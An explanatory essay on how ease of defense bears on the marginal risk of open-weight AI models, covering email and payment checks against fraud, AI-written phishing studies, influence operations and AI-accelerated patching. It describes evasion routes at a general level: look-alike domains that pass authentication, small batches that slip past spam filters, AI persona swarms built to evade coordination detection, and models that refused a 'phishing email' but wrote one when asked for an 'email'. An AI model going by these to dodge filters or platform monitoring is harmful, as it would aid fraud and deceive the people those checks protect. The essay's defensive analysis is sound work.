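# How the Ease of Defense Affects the Marginal Risk of Open AI Models

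## What does ease of defense mean in a judgment of marginal risk?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude is closed, which means Anthropic keeps the weights private and users send requests to the model over the internet. Most developers who publish weights don't publish their training data or training code, though many people call their models "open source".

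Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and they let a hospital or a bank run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anybody. They also remove the developer's usual controls. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer sees how people use them, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer also can't undo the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere.

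Once an open model is released, most of the protection has to come from outside it, through mail filters, software vendors, DNA manufacturers, police and courts. Ease of defense is how easily people and institutions can build new protections, or strengthen existing ones, against the risk the release adds.

### Added risk, and added to what

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology and models make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for judging it that later writers have adopted. In one of the paper's examples, an open language model can give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but Wikipedia offers the same information, so the release duplicates an existing risk.

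Marginal risk depends on the baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with web search, with older software, or with the same model offered only through its developer's servers. The last comparison requires checking how well the developer's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe.

A known weakness of marginal risk is that if analysts compare each release with the one before it, every release can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises this problem. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that researchers should disregard the arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Researchers should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to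 make. Somebody who accepts that advice will give less weight to the argument that something is already available than the marginal-risk approach does.

The framework has six steps. The analyst (1) identifies the threat and the people behind it, (2) describes the risk that exists without open models, (3) describes the defenses that exist without them, (4) looks for evidence that open models add risk, (5) asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and (6) states the uncertainties and assumptions.

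### Defenses in place and defenses to come

Step three concerns existing defenses, meaning protections already in use before the release. Some are technical, such as filters that catch phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Others are legal, such as laws that punish the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Existing defenses often work against new tools for causing harm. A phishing filter, for example, can catch an email whether a person or a machine wrote it. This step also has to consider volume, because some defenses fail when there is too much harmful material to handle. AI-generated abuse material may overwhelm the police units that investigate such crimes, even where the law needs no change.

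In step five, Kapoor and colleagues ask the analyst to anticipate how defenders will respond to a new threat, instead of assuming society stays as it was on the day of release. Open models may contribute to this response. The paper's examples include better detectors of disinformation and better "fuzzers", programs that feed software many unusual inputs to expose its flaws.

The two steps call for different evidence. An analyst can measure how well an existing defense works, such as how much fraud a filter stops or how many cases a police unit closes. Ease of defense is a forecast that depends on whether a fix exists, who would have to adopt it, who would pay, and how attackers would adapt. Much of it therefore ends up among the assumptions in step six. When Kapoor and colleagues analyzed software flaws, for instance, they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers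 to the best detection tools and would invest in using them. An analyst who confuses the two steps will underestimate the risk by counting a filter that nobody has built, or overestimate it by ignoring every possible improvement.

Earlier research often did not assess how easily misuse could be defended against. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in all but one, a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular victim, described the threat clearly but hardly analyzed how well the protections built into email services and operating systems stop such messages. A 2023 paper by Micah Musser on disinformation gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing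 it through accounts that escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be the larger expense. They judged the six studies insufficient to show that open models had added risk, though they did not call them wrong. A study that never examined the defenses also cannot show that they would have worked.

An example with invented numbers shows the two steps separately. Suppose that fraudsters send one million scam messages a month and a mail filter stops 99% of them. An open-weight model then lets the fraudsters send ten times as many, and the mail provider later improves its filter.

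| Hypothetical situation | Messages sent per month | Share the filter stops | Messages that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| After the release, same filter | 10,000,000 | 99% | 100,000 |
| After the release, better filter | 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 |

Because the existing filter also works on the new messages, the release adds 90,000 arriving messages a month instead of nine million. Ease of defense concerns the provider's next step, which is to reduce arrivals from 100,000 back to 10,000. To do this, the provider has to cut the share of messages that get through in proportion to the growth in volume. A tenfold increase requires a filter that stops 99.9% of messages, and a hundredfold increase would require one that stops 99.99%.

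With the better filter in place, the added harm is zero, at least as measured by messages that arrive. But the filter costs money, and people are harmed before it exists. If the provider needs three months to build it, 270,000 additional scam messages reach people in the meantime, and the filter does not recover the money those victims lose.

The marginal risk is zero only if the AI-written messages are no more persuasive than the old ones, the fraudsters don't learn to evade the new filter, and the filter doesn't start discarding legitimate mail. The provider must also have improved the filter because of the release. If the provider would have improved it anyway, only 1,000 scams a month would have arrived without the model, so the release would account for 9,000 of the 10,000.

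### Whether a fix is possible and affordable

The reasoning behind step five is older than the framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of text generators, but held back the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. The company called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

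Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments work for software because of particular facts about software, which may not hold elsewhere. They asked when disclosing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. How much it helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors and on how many people would start working on a solution. It also depends on whether an effective solution is available and whether spreading it would be too difficult or costly. These last two conditions amount to what Kapoor and colleagues later called ease of defense.

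Each condition involves smaller questions. Is the weakness fundamental to the system, or would a superficial change remove it? Can defenders detect the attack, and does detection stop or deter it? Could one central body impose the solution, or would many people each have to act?

Software flaws are easy to defend against on most of these counts. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. (How far this still holds when AI finds the flaws is a separate question.) Flaws in mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in each building. Scientists have found no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so knowledge of how to make a virus may give defenders little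 to work with. Similarly, the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to patch than software, on average, because so much of that misuse exploits social systems. Their main example is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, a useful and very old habit that no vendor can remove with an update. Telling the public to be suspicious may also lead people to distrust true information along with false.

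Shevlane and Dafoe saw two difficulties with automatic detection of AI-generated content, which many researchers hoped would solve the problem. First, attackers can train their systems against a detector until the output passes. Second, a detector that works in principle may be impractical to deploy. Catching a cloned voice, for example, could require somebody to monitor telephone calls, spend heavily on computing and tolerate false alarms about ordinary conversations.

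Their conclusion was tentative. It concerned the publication of AI research in general, including model weights, and they accepted that some technical, institutional or behavioral remedy would exist in many cases. It is best read as a warning against assuming that openness favors the defender, rather than a judgment about any particular harm. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) has since modeled two of the factors mathematically, as the rate at which attackers would obtain an equivalent capability anyway and the rate at which defenders put protection in place.

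### Changing a capability or adapting to it

The mail filter in the example acts only between the sending of a message and its arrival. Defenders can also intervene at other points, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) maps along a causal chain: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider consequences.

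Measures at the start of this chain change the capability itself or limit who has it. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or offer it only through the company's own servers. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation acts later, reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues compare the distinction to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or prepare society for the warming that happens anyway.

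Adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate all three with one spear-phishing attack, in which a criminal uses a model to write tailored emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to gain access to its confidential files.

- **Avoid.** The company makes the names and contact details of its staff hard to obtain, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. A credible threat of punishment works at the same point.
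- **Defend.** The emails have gone out. The company trains its staff to recognize them, installs tools that flag suspicious messages, and restricts the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- **Remedy.** The criminal has the files and sells them to a foreign state. False documents that the company planted among the real ones now mislead the buyer. Governments can also reduce the incentive for employees to go and work for that state, which may need their unwritten know-how to make sense of the documents.

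An analyst who looks only at email flagging would miss most of this and rate the threat as harder to defend against than it is. Bernardi and colleagues use "defence" only for the middle kind of measure, while Kapoor and colleagues use it more broadly, for the whole list. Bernardi and colleagues describe this broader sense as similar or identical to their "adaptation", although Kapoor and colleagues deal only with deliberate misuse, not accidents.

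This contrast matters especially for open-weight models. A developer can modify a capability before release, but afterwards cannot enforce the change on copies other people have. Adaptation can continue as long as the model is in use. Bernardi and colleagues add that capability-modifying measures will become less effective for closed models too, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organizations can afford to build a given capability, it gets harder to restrain all of them. Bernardi and colleagues insist that this does not justify risky releases, since adaptation can fail too.

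Their term for a society's capacity to adapt is resilience. Other writers use the term more broadly, to include the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Interest in resilience has grown since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made it a fourth pillar of AI safety research, next to risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) even lets it influence how capable a model may be before release becomes unacceptable. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, little concrete research exists on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and the report's own examples come from threats that did not involve AI. A forecast under step five will often have to extrapolate from such cases.

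Ease of defense also differs greatly between harms. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) contrast software, where defenders may need only a few weeks' head start, with biology, where vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) assessed two cases in full. They judged that AI tools that find software flaws posed a low marginal risk and that there were several ways to defend against it. For sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable and plausible defenses hard. Both judgments describe the open models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defenses did.

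## Can spam, fraud and influence operations be stopped without detecting AI-written text?

Many defenses against spam and fraud work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Mail providers check which server sent an email and how that server has behaved before. Banks check where a payment is going, and social media companies look for accounts that act together. These defenses are content-agnostic, meaning they act on senders, accounts, payments or behavior and do not depend on who or what produced the content.

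Content-agnostic defenses, such as a bank's check on the receiving account, are especially useful against open-weight models because criminals can't switch them off by running the model themselves. A developer might design a model to leave a watermark in its text, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. Content-agnostic defenses also have gaps, the largest being payments that victims make willingly to a criminal they trust.

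### One scam email, from sending to payment

Suppose a fraudster learns that a building firm buys timber from a certain supplier. The fraudster emails the firm's accounts clerk, posing as the supplier, says it has changed banks, and asks the clerk to pay the next invoice of $40,000 into a new account. The email also links to a page that imitates the firm's email login. The FBI calls this kind of fraud business email compromise.

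The first checks happen before the clerk sees the email. Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so the fraudster could type the supplier's. Three standards now make this harder by using records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes in the internet's public directory of names.

- SPF, or Sender Policy Framework, is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The clerk's mail provider compares the server that delivered the message with the list. But SPF applies to a return address that the clerk normally doesn't see. A fraudster can put their own domain there, pass the check, and still show the supplier's address in the "From" line.
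- DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, is a cryptographic signature. The supplier's server signs each message with a secret key, and the mail provider verifies the signature with a public key from the supplier's records. A valid signature shows that the signing domain sent the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signing domain can still differ from the one in the "From" line.
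- DMARC, or Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, closes this gap. The mail provider checks that the domain in the "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The supplier's DMARC record also states how providers should treat mail that fails, for example by refusing it or moving it to the spam folder.

If the supplier has set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC and asked email providers to refuse messages that fail the checks, the forged email is blocked however well it is written. The fraudster can get around this by registering a domain one letter different from the supplier's and setting up the three standards correctly for it. The email then passes, because the standards verify only which domain sent a message, not whether the domain's owner is honest. The fraudster can also break into the supplier's real mailbox and send the email from there.

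A look-alike domain then faces a second set of checks. Mail providers track the reputation of each sending server and domain, based on its age, how much mail it has sent, and how often people have reported that mail as spam. A domain registered last week has no good record, and a sudden burst of thousands of messages from it is suspicious in itself. Providers also compare links with lists of known fraudulent sites, and some open the linked page in an isolated environment to see what it does.

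If the clerk follows the link and types a password into the fake login page, sign-in protection can still keep the fraudster out of the account. A one-time code helps somewhat, although the fake page can pass it to the real site. A passkey, which is a secret key stored on the clerk's device, is stronger because it is tied to the real site's domain and doesn't work on an imitation.

The last checks are on the $40,000 payment itself. In some countries, including Britain, the bank compares the name the clerk entered with the name on the receiving account and warns the clerk if they differ. A bank can also delay a large first payment to a new account, which gives the clerk time to phone the supplier on a number the firm already has. If the clerk has already sent the money, the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze it.

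The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a payment check that stopped a fraud without relying on the wording of the scam email. In March 2025 a Missouri resident buying a property received false payment instructions and sent over $1.3 million to a stranger's account. Scammers had told the account's owner, also a victim, to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the receiving bank freeze the account. In April a city government in Oregon, deceived by a different email, sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account and alerted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the money.

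Freezing stolen money depends on speed, and it saves little compared with total losses. The FBI started this process in 3,900 incidents in 2025, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. The frozen money was equal to about 3% of all losses reported to the center that year. Criminals who take over a bank account can split the money into 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different banks, which makes it harder to freeze.

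On this path, better prose helps the fraudster only to get past a filter that looks for familiar wording and to overcome the clerk's suspicion. Bad spelling used to expose many scams, and a language model removes it. But the fraudster still needs domains with a clean history to send messages from and bank accounts to receive the money, and generating more messages does not provide either. AI agents can automate some of that work, such as registering domains, but each new domain still starts without a reputation.

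### Cheap writing and successful delivery

Much of the concern about AI and phishing goes back to a study that dealt only with writing the emails. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turn each page into a short biography. OpenAI's models then wrote tailored emails for more than 600 of the members, at a fraction of a cent each. Hazell also tried a version of Meta's open-weight LLaMA that other developers had trained further. At first glance its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its output varied more in quality.

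Hazell argued that researching a target takes work, so criminals who tailor their emails have had to concentrate on the few people with the most money or power. If a model does the work for almost nothing, it becomes worthwhile to send tailored emails to ordinary people too.

Kapoor and colleagues did not accept the study as evidence of added risk from open models because it did not test whether the emails would get past existing protections. A cheaper email is of no use to fraudsters if it goes to the spam folder. The argument also assumed that writing had been a significant expense, though fraudsters could already produce text cheaply without AI.

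Later studies sent phishing emails to real people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email, and between 30% and 44% clicked when GPT-4 had written it. Emails that people wrote with the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a phishing email credible and relevant to its target, did much better than GPT-4's, at 69% to 79%.

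A year later, the lead had disappeared. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people at and around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. The participants had given their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails, but learned about the phishing only afterwards. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile, and wrote an email based on it.

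| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, 12% is three people, and the 54% figures have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The experiment shows that tailored emails worked much better than ordinary spam, but it is too small to show that AI and human experts are equally effective.

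The bigger difference was in cost. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes, while the automated tool did it for around four cents. For a hundred targets, that is about 57 hours of work by hand or around four dollars with the tool. The human experts had saved time by sending their whole group the same email about an interdisciplinary research project, which suited students and researchers but would not suit a more varied group. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, which supports Hazell's economic argument.

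The study tested delivery only in passing. When the researchers tested ordinary spam from their own inboxes, many email programs blocked it, often because it contained text or links that people had reported before. They toned the email down until every program they tested accepted it. They also sent the study's emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters. The results therefore show how people respond to phishing emails that reach them, but not how many would arrive if a criminal sent a hundred thousand. Even after someone clicks, sign-in and payment checks can still prevent a theft.

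Even so, the pre-test points to a weakness. Filters that match known text can't recognize an email that a model has written for one recipient, and small batches from many senders don't produce the burst that volume checks detect. Defenders can still use the sender's identity. Heiding and colleagues had to send from their own domain, and the sender was the feature that most often made participants suspicious.

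A filter can also classify an email by its purpose without determining who wrote it. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which rated 97% of them suspicious. It raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but with so few emails, that result would be unsurprising even if the model wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten. A mail provider could not accept an error rate near that, because people would lose genuine mail every day.

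In the same study, most of the models refused to write a "phishing email" but wrote one when asked for just an "email". A good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, so stricter refusals would also block ordinary business emails. Since closed models already wrote such emails on request, an open model of similar ability added little to what a fraudster could write. However, the developer of a closed model can notice and suspend an account that produces thousands of these emails, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

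### When the victim trusts the criminal

A telephone call bypasses most of the checks on the building firm's email, because it has no link to scan and no message to hold in a spam folder. Some phone companies can verify that a caller is entitled to use a number, but not who is speaking. Listeners judge that from the voice, so a cloned voice can deceive them, as in the fraud on a company that Shevlane and Dafoe used as their example.

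The FBI describes two common uses of voice cloning: criminals imitate an executive to request a payment, or a relative who claims to be in trouble and need money at once. The second kind, which the FBI calls a distress scam, cost victims over $5 million in 2025. That is small compared with losses from other kinds of fraud, but victims who never learn that the voice was artificial won't report that it was.

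People can defend against a cloned voice without analyzing the sound. A clerk who gets a call from an executive asking for a payment can hang up and call the executive back on a known number. A company can require a second person to approve each large payment, and a family can agree on a password. These measures cost little, but each company or family has to adopt them separately, and people have to remember to use them during a call designed to frighten or hurry them. By contrast, an email provider's filter protects even people who have never thought about phishing.

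Long investment scams are even harder to stop. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use human trafficking victims as forced labor. The scammer contacts the victim through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app and soon moves the conversation to a private messaging service. Over a long period, the scammer gains the victim's trust and recommends an investment site, which shows false profits and offers loans so the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the site demands taxes and fees, and then the scammers disappear.

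Hardly any of the checks that protected the building firm apply here. The scammer doesn't need to forge a domain or steal a password, because the victim signs in to their own bank account on their own device and sends money to the account they mean to pay. A name check finds no mismatch if the scammer has given the name on the account. If the bank delays the payment and asks about it, the victim may insist on going ahead. Once the money has been converted to cryptocurrency and left the victim's control, usually no bank can reverse the transfer.

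AI makes such fraud cheaper because the main labor cost is talking to victims. The FBI reports that scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse an investment. Filters that look for repeated text find fewer matches when every victim receives different messages.

Outsiders can still interrupt the fraud if they find the victim in time. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI uses complaints and other information to identify people who are being defrauded and contacts them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom had not realized they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The program doesn't depend on detecting AI-written text, but an investigator has to reach each victim, and the FBI received almost 73,000 complaints about investment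 fraud that year.

Defenders can also target the resources that scammers use against many victims at once, such as fake investment sites, the accounts that receive the money, and the internet companies that carry the traffic. A US government task force, the Scam Center Strike Force, is trying to seize or disable the American facilities and accounts that scam organizations use. How hard banks try to stop scams depends partly on who reimburses the victims.

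### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI's complaint center received reports of $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints labeled "AI related" accounted for $893 million of this, or 4.3%. The table gives the same comparison for several types of fraud.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All reported losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints labeled AI-related ($ million) | Share |
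|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 216 | 10 | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

The label means only that the information in the complaint refers to AI. The figure could be too low, because the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was involved. It could also be too high, because a complaint about a worthless fund that promised profits from "AI trading" might carry the label even if people wrote every message. So the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for fraud that used AI, or for fraud that would not have happened without it. The label also doesn't distinguish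 open models from closed ones.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI-enabled scams are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, but its totals for each type of fraud show where losses have grown. Between 2023 and 2025, losses to business email compromise rose by only 3%, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion, and complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by 36%. Investment fraud losses rose by 89%, from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, and that increase accounted for about half of the growth in all reported losses.

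We would expect this pattern if checks on senders and payments were working while fraud moved to private conversations, but it doesn't prove that this happened. The numbers depend on what people choose to report and on how the FBI classifies it. Each complaint can have only one type, so an investment scam that starts with an email may be counted as investment fraud. Investment fraud also grew for reasons unrelated to AI, including the use of cryptocurrency, which was involved in $7.2 billion of the 2025 investment losses.

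### Why propaganda needs more than text

An influence operation is an organized and usually covert attempt to change what people believe or how they behave. Like a scam email, it has to get through several steps to succeed. Suppose a government wants voters in another country to believe a false story about a candidate. Its staff write the story, open accounts under invented names, and keep those accounts running long enough to look ordinary. Then they have to attract followers, or get the platform's recommendation system to show the posts to people who don't follow them. Even then, readers may ignore or disbelieve the story.

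A language model makes writing posts cheap and helps keep accounts active, but it doesn't provide an audience. An account without followers gains little from posting ten times as often. Kapoor and colleagues found that Musser's study of disinformation left out the expense of distribution. The study also did not assess several defenses, including moderation based on behavior or on the connections between accounts, and better tests to keep bots from registering.

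An operation from before generative AI shows how hard it is to find an audience. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, ran a large network of false Twitter accounts during the American election campaign. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the material, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, so a lack of measurable persuasion doesn't mean the operation failed entirely.

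To find such networks, platforms look for coordinated behavior. Independent people rarely post the same links within seconds of each other, hour after hour, or share the same unusual sequence of posts. When a group of accounts does, it is unlikely to be chance, and the platform can investigate and remove the whole group. A shared device or registration date can strengthen the case. Moderators don't have to decide whether a machine wrote a story or whether it is true, which is useful in politics, where people would dispute any company's judgment of the truth.

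Persuasion experiments measure how AI-written text affects people who have agreed to read it. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings, and Schroeder and colleagues report that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. On a social network, however, the operator of an influence campaign first has to reach people and hold their attention, and these experiments don't estimate how often that would succeed.

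Companies have begun to sell help with distribution as well. Marcus's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* describes Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that advertises a way to direct thousands of social media accounts. The company runs the accounts on physical devices so that their activity resembles a person's. Marcus also describes documents about GoLaxy, a system that combines large-scale data collection, profiles of individuals and AI personas. These examples show that people are building tools to evade behavioral checks. But an advertisement and internal documents don't show how many people such accounts reached or whether platforms removed them.

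### AI personas that behave like separate people

The most serious challenge to behavior-based defense is a network whose members don't behave alike, which Schroeder and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents also need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

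Older networks of fake accounts were easy to link because they repeated the same text on a schedule. AI agents with different writing styles, realistic portraits and irregular posting times can avoid the similarities that older detectors look for. A swarm of these agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the one that works best. It might persuade people more by looking like a crowd than by argument, since people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think.

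Open-weight models matter more for a campaign that runs thousands of personas for months than for a single phishing email. Running the campaign through a closed model leaves a record with the model's developer, who may detect the pattern and close the accounts. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines leaves no such record, so the social media platform has to find the network by itself.

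It is still uncertain how well swarms would work against real people. In simulations reported in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated AI agents moved beliefs in a chosen direction, and the new beliefs soon became stable. But real users have friends, habits and other sources of news, and platforms can intervene. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms they describe as conditional, and they mention growing public skepticism toward unverified content as a trend that could limit them.

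As of October 2026, the evidence did not show a fully developed threat. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as emerging rather than entrenched. It also notes that unequal amounts of training data in different languages may limit fully autonomous operations. It is therefore more useful to ask to what extent an operation has the abilities in the definition than whether it is a swarm. For example, the older methods can still detect a network whose text varies but whose accounts share a single registration pattern.

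Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits, rather than relying mainly on detecting AI-written text. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms of AI agents before real ones appear. Agents that sound different still have to promote the same goal, so analysts can look for clusters of accounts whose opinions shift together. But genuine political movements also produce sudden bursts of similar opinion, so using a detector sensitive enough to catch a careful swarm may silence real people. Attackers can also train their agents to imitate a grassroots campaign.

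For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to gather stronger evidence of who is behind an account. A service could verify that each account belongs to a person while letting that person post anonymously, and repeat the check periodically in case someone else has taken over the account. It could also charge a symbolic fee. At a hypothetical $1 a month, a real user would pay $12 a year and an operator with 10,000 personas would pay $120,000, which would discourage a small group more than a government.

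Identity checks also create problems for legitimate users. Millions of people online lack identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and records that connect dissidents to their posts may endanger them. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts. Platforms may be reluctant to act because false accounts increase the activity figures that their advertising income depends on. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest outside audits of automated traffic, and financial penalties such as exclusion from advertising markets.

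Some operations don't need a large human audience. A swarm that harasses a journalist has to reach only one person, and it may drive that person out of public life before moderators realize the abuse is coordinated. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has published duplicate articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models, so that later models might repeat the false stories in their answers. Removing social media accounts does nothing against such websites, so the companies that gather the training data would have to recognize the sites and leave them out.

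## Can software be repaired as fast as AI finds its flaws?

Software is considered easy to defend mainly because vendors can patch it quickly. But in 2026, AI began to find flaws much faster than people could repair them. Companies fixed their own code fastest, while repairs were slowest in open-source projects, where outsiders report flaws to the often unpaid people who maintain the code.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The results show how fast defenders can work when they have a strong model first. If a developer published the weights of a comparable model, attackers could start searching for flaws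 the same day.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Remediation is the whole process of fixing a flaw, from discovering and confirming it to writing, testing and releasing a patch and installing it on the systems in use. One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and then run a fake banking site that looked genuine.

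AI has sped up the discovery of flaws the most. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Confirmation still depends largely on people. A model can help by writing a working attack, as Mythos Preview did for wolfSSL, but somebody has to check that the flaw is real, not already fixed, and important in practice. Anthropic had six security firms do this for open-source software. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. In October Anthropic was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings",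 according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

AI can also draft a patch, though a developer has to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. In the spring of 2026, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

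Testing continues after the developer releases a patch. A bank that receives a patch for its database software must check whether its own payment system still works with the new version. Computers can run many of these tests, but the bank may allow changes to the live system only during a few quiet hours at the weekend. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) lists such maintenance windows among the limits on patching, along with dependence on vendors and uncertainty about who is responsible for a system.

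Even a good patch can fail to reach the software people use. Open-source developers usually work on a main copy of the code, while most people run an older, released version. After fixing the main copy, a maintainer has to transfer the fix to each release the project still supports, which is called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for missed backports and found thousands of cases, according to the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Backporting is mostly manual, and small projects often neglect it. An attacker can read the fix in the public main copy and use it to attack released versions that lack it.

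Installation is the step of a repair whose speed varies most between products, and a faster AI model doesn't remove the delays. Firefox can update itself within days on most computers. wolfSSL is a library built into devices such as routers and cameras, so each manufacturer has to produce new software for its device, and the owner then has to install it. A factory may stop a machine for updates only once or twice a year, and a hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer supports it.

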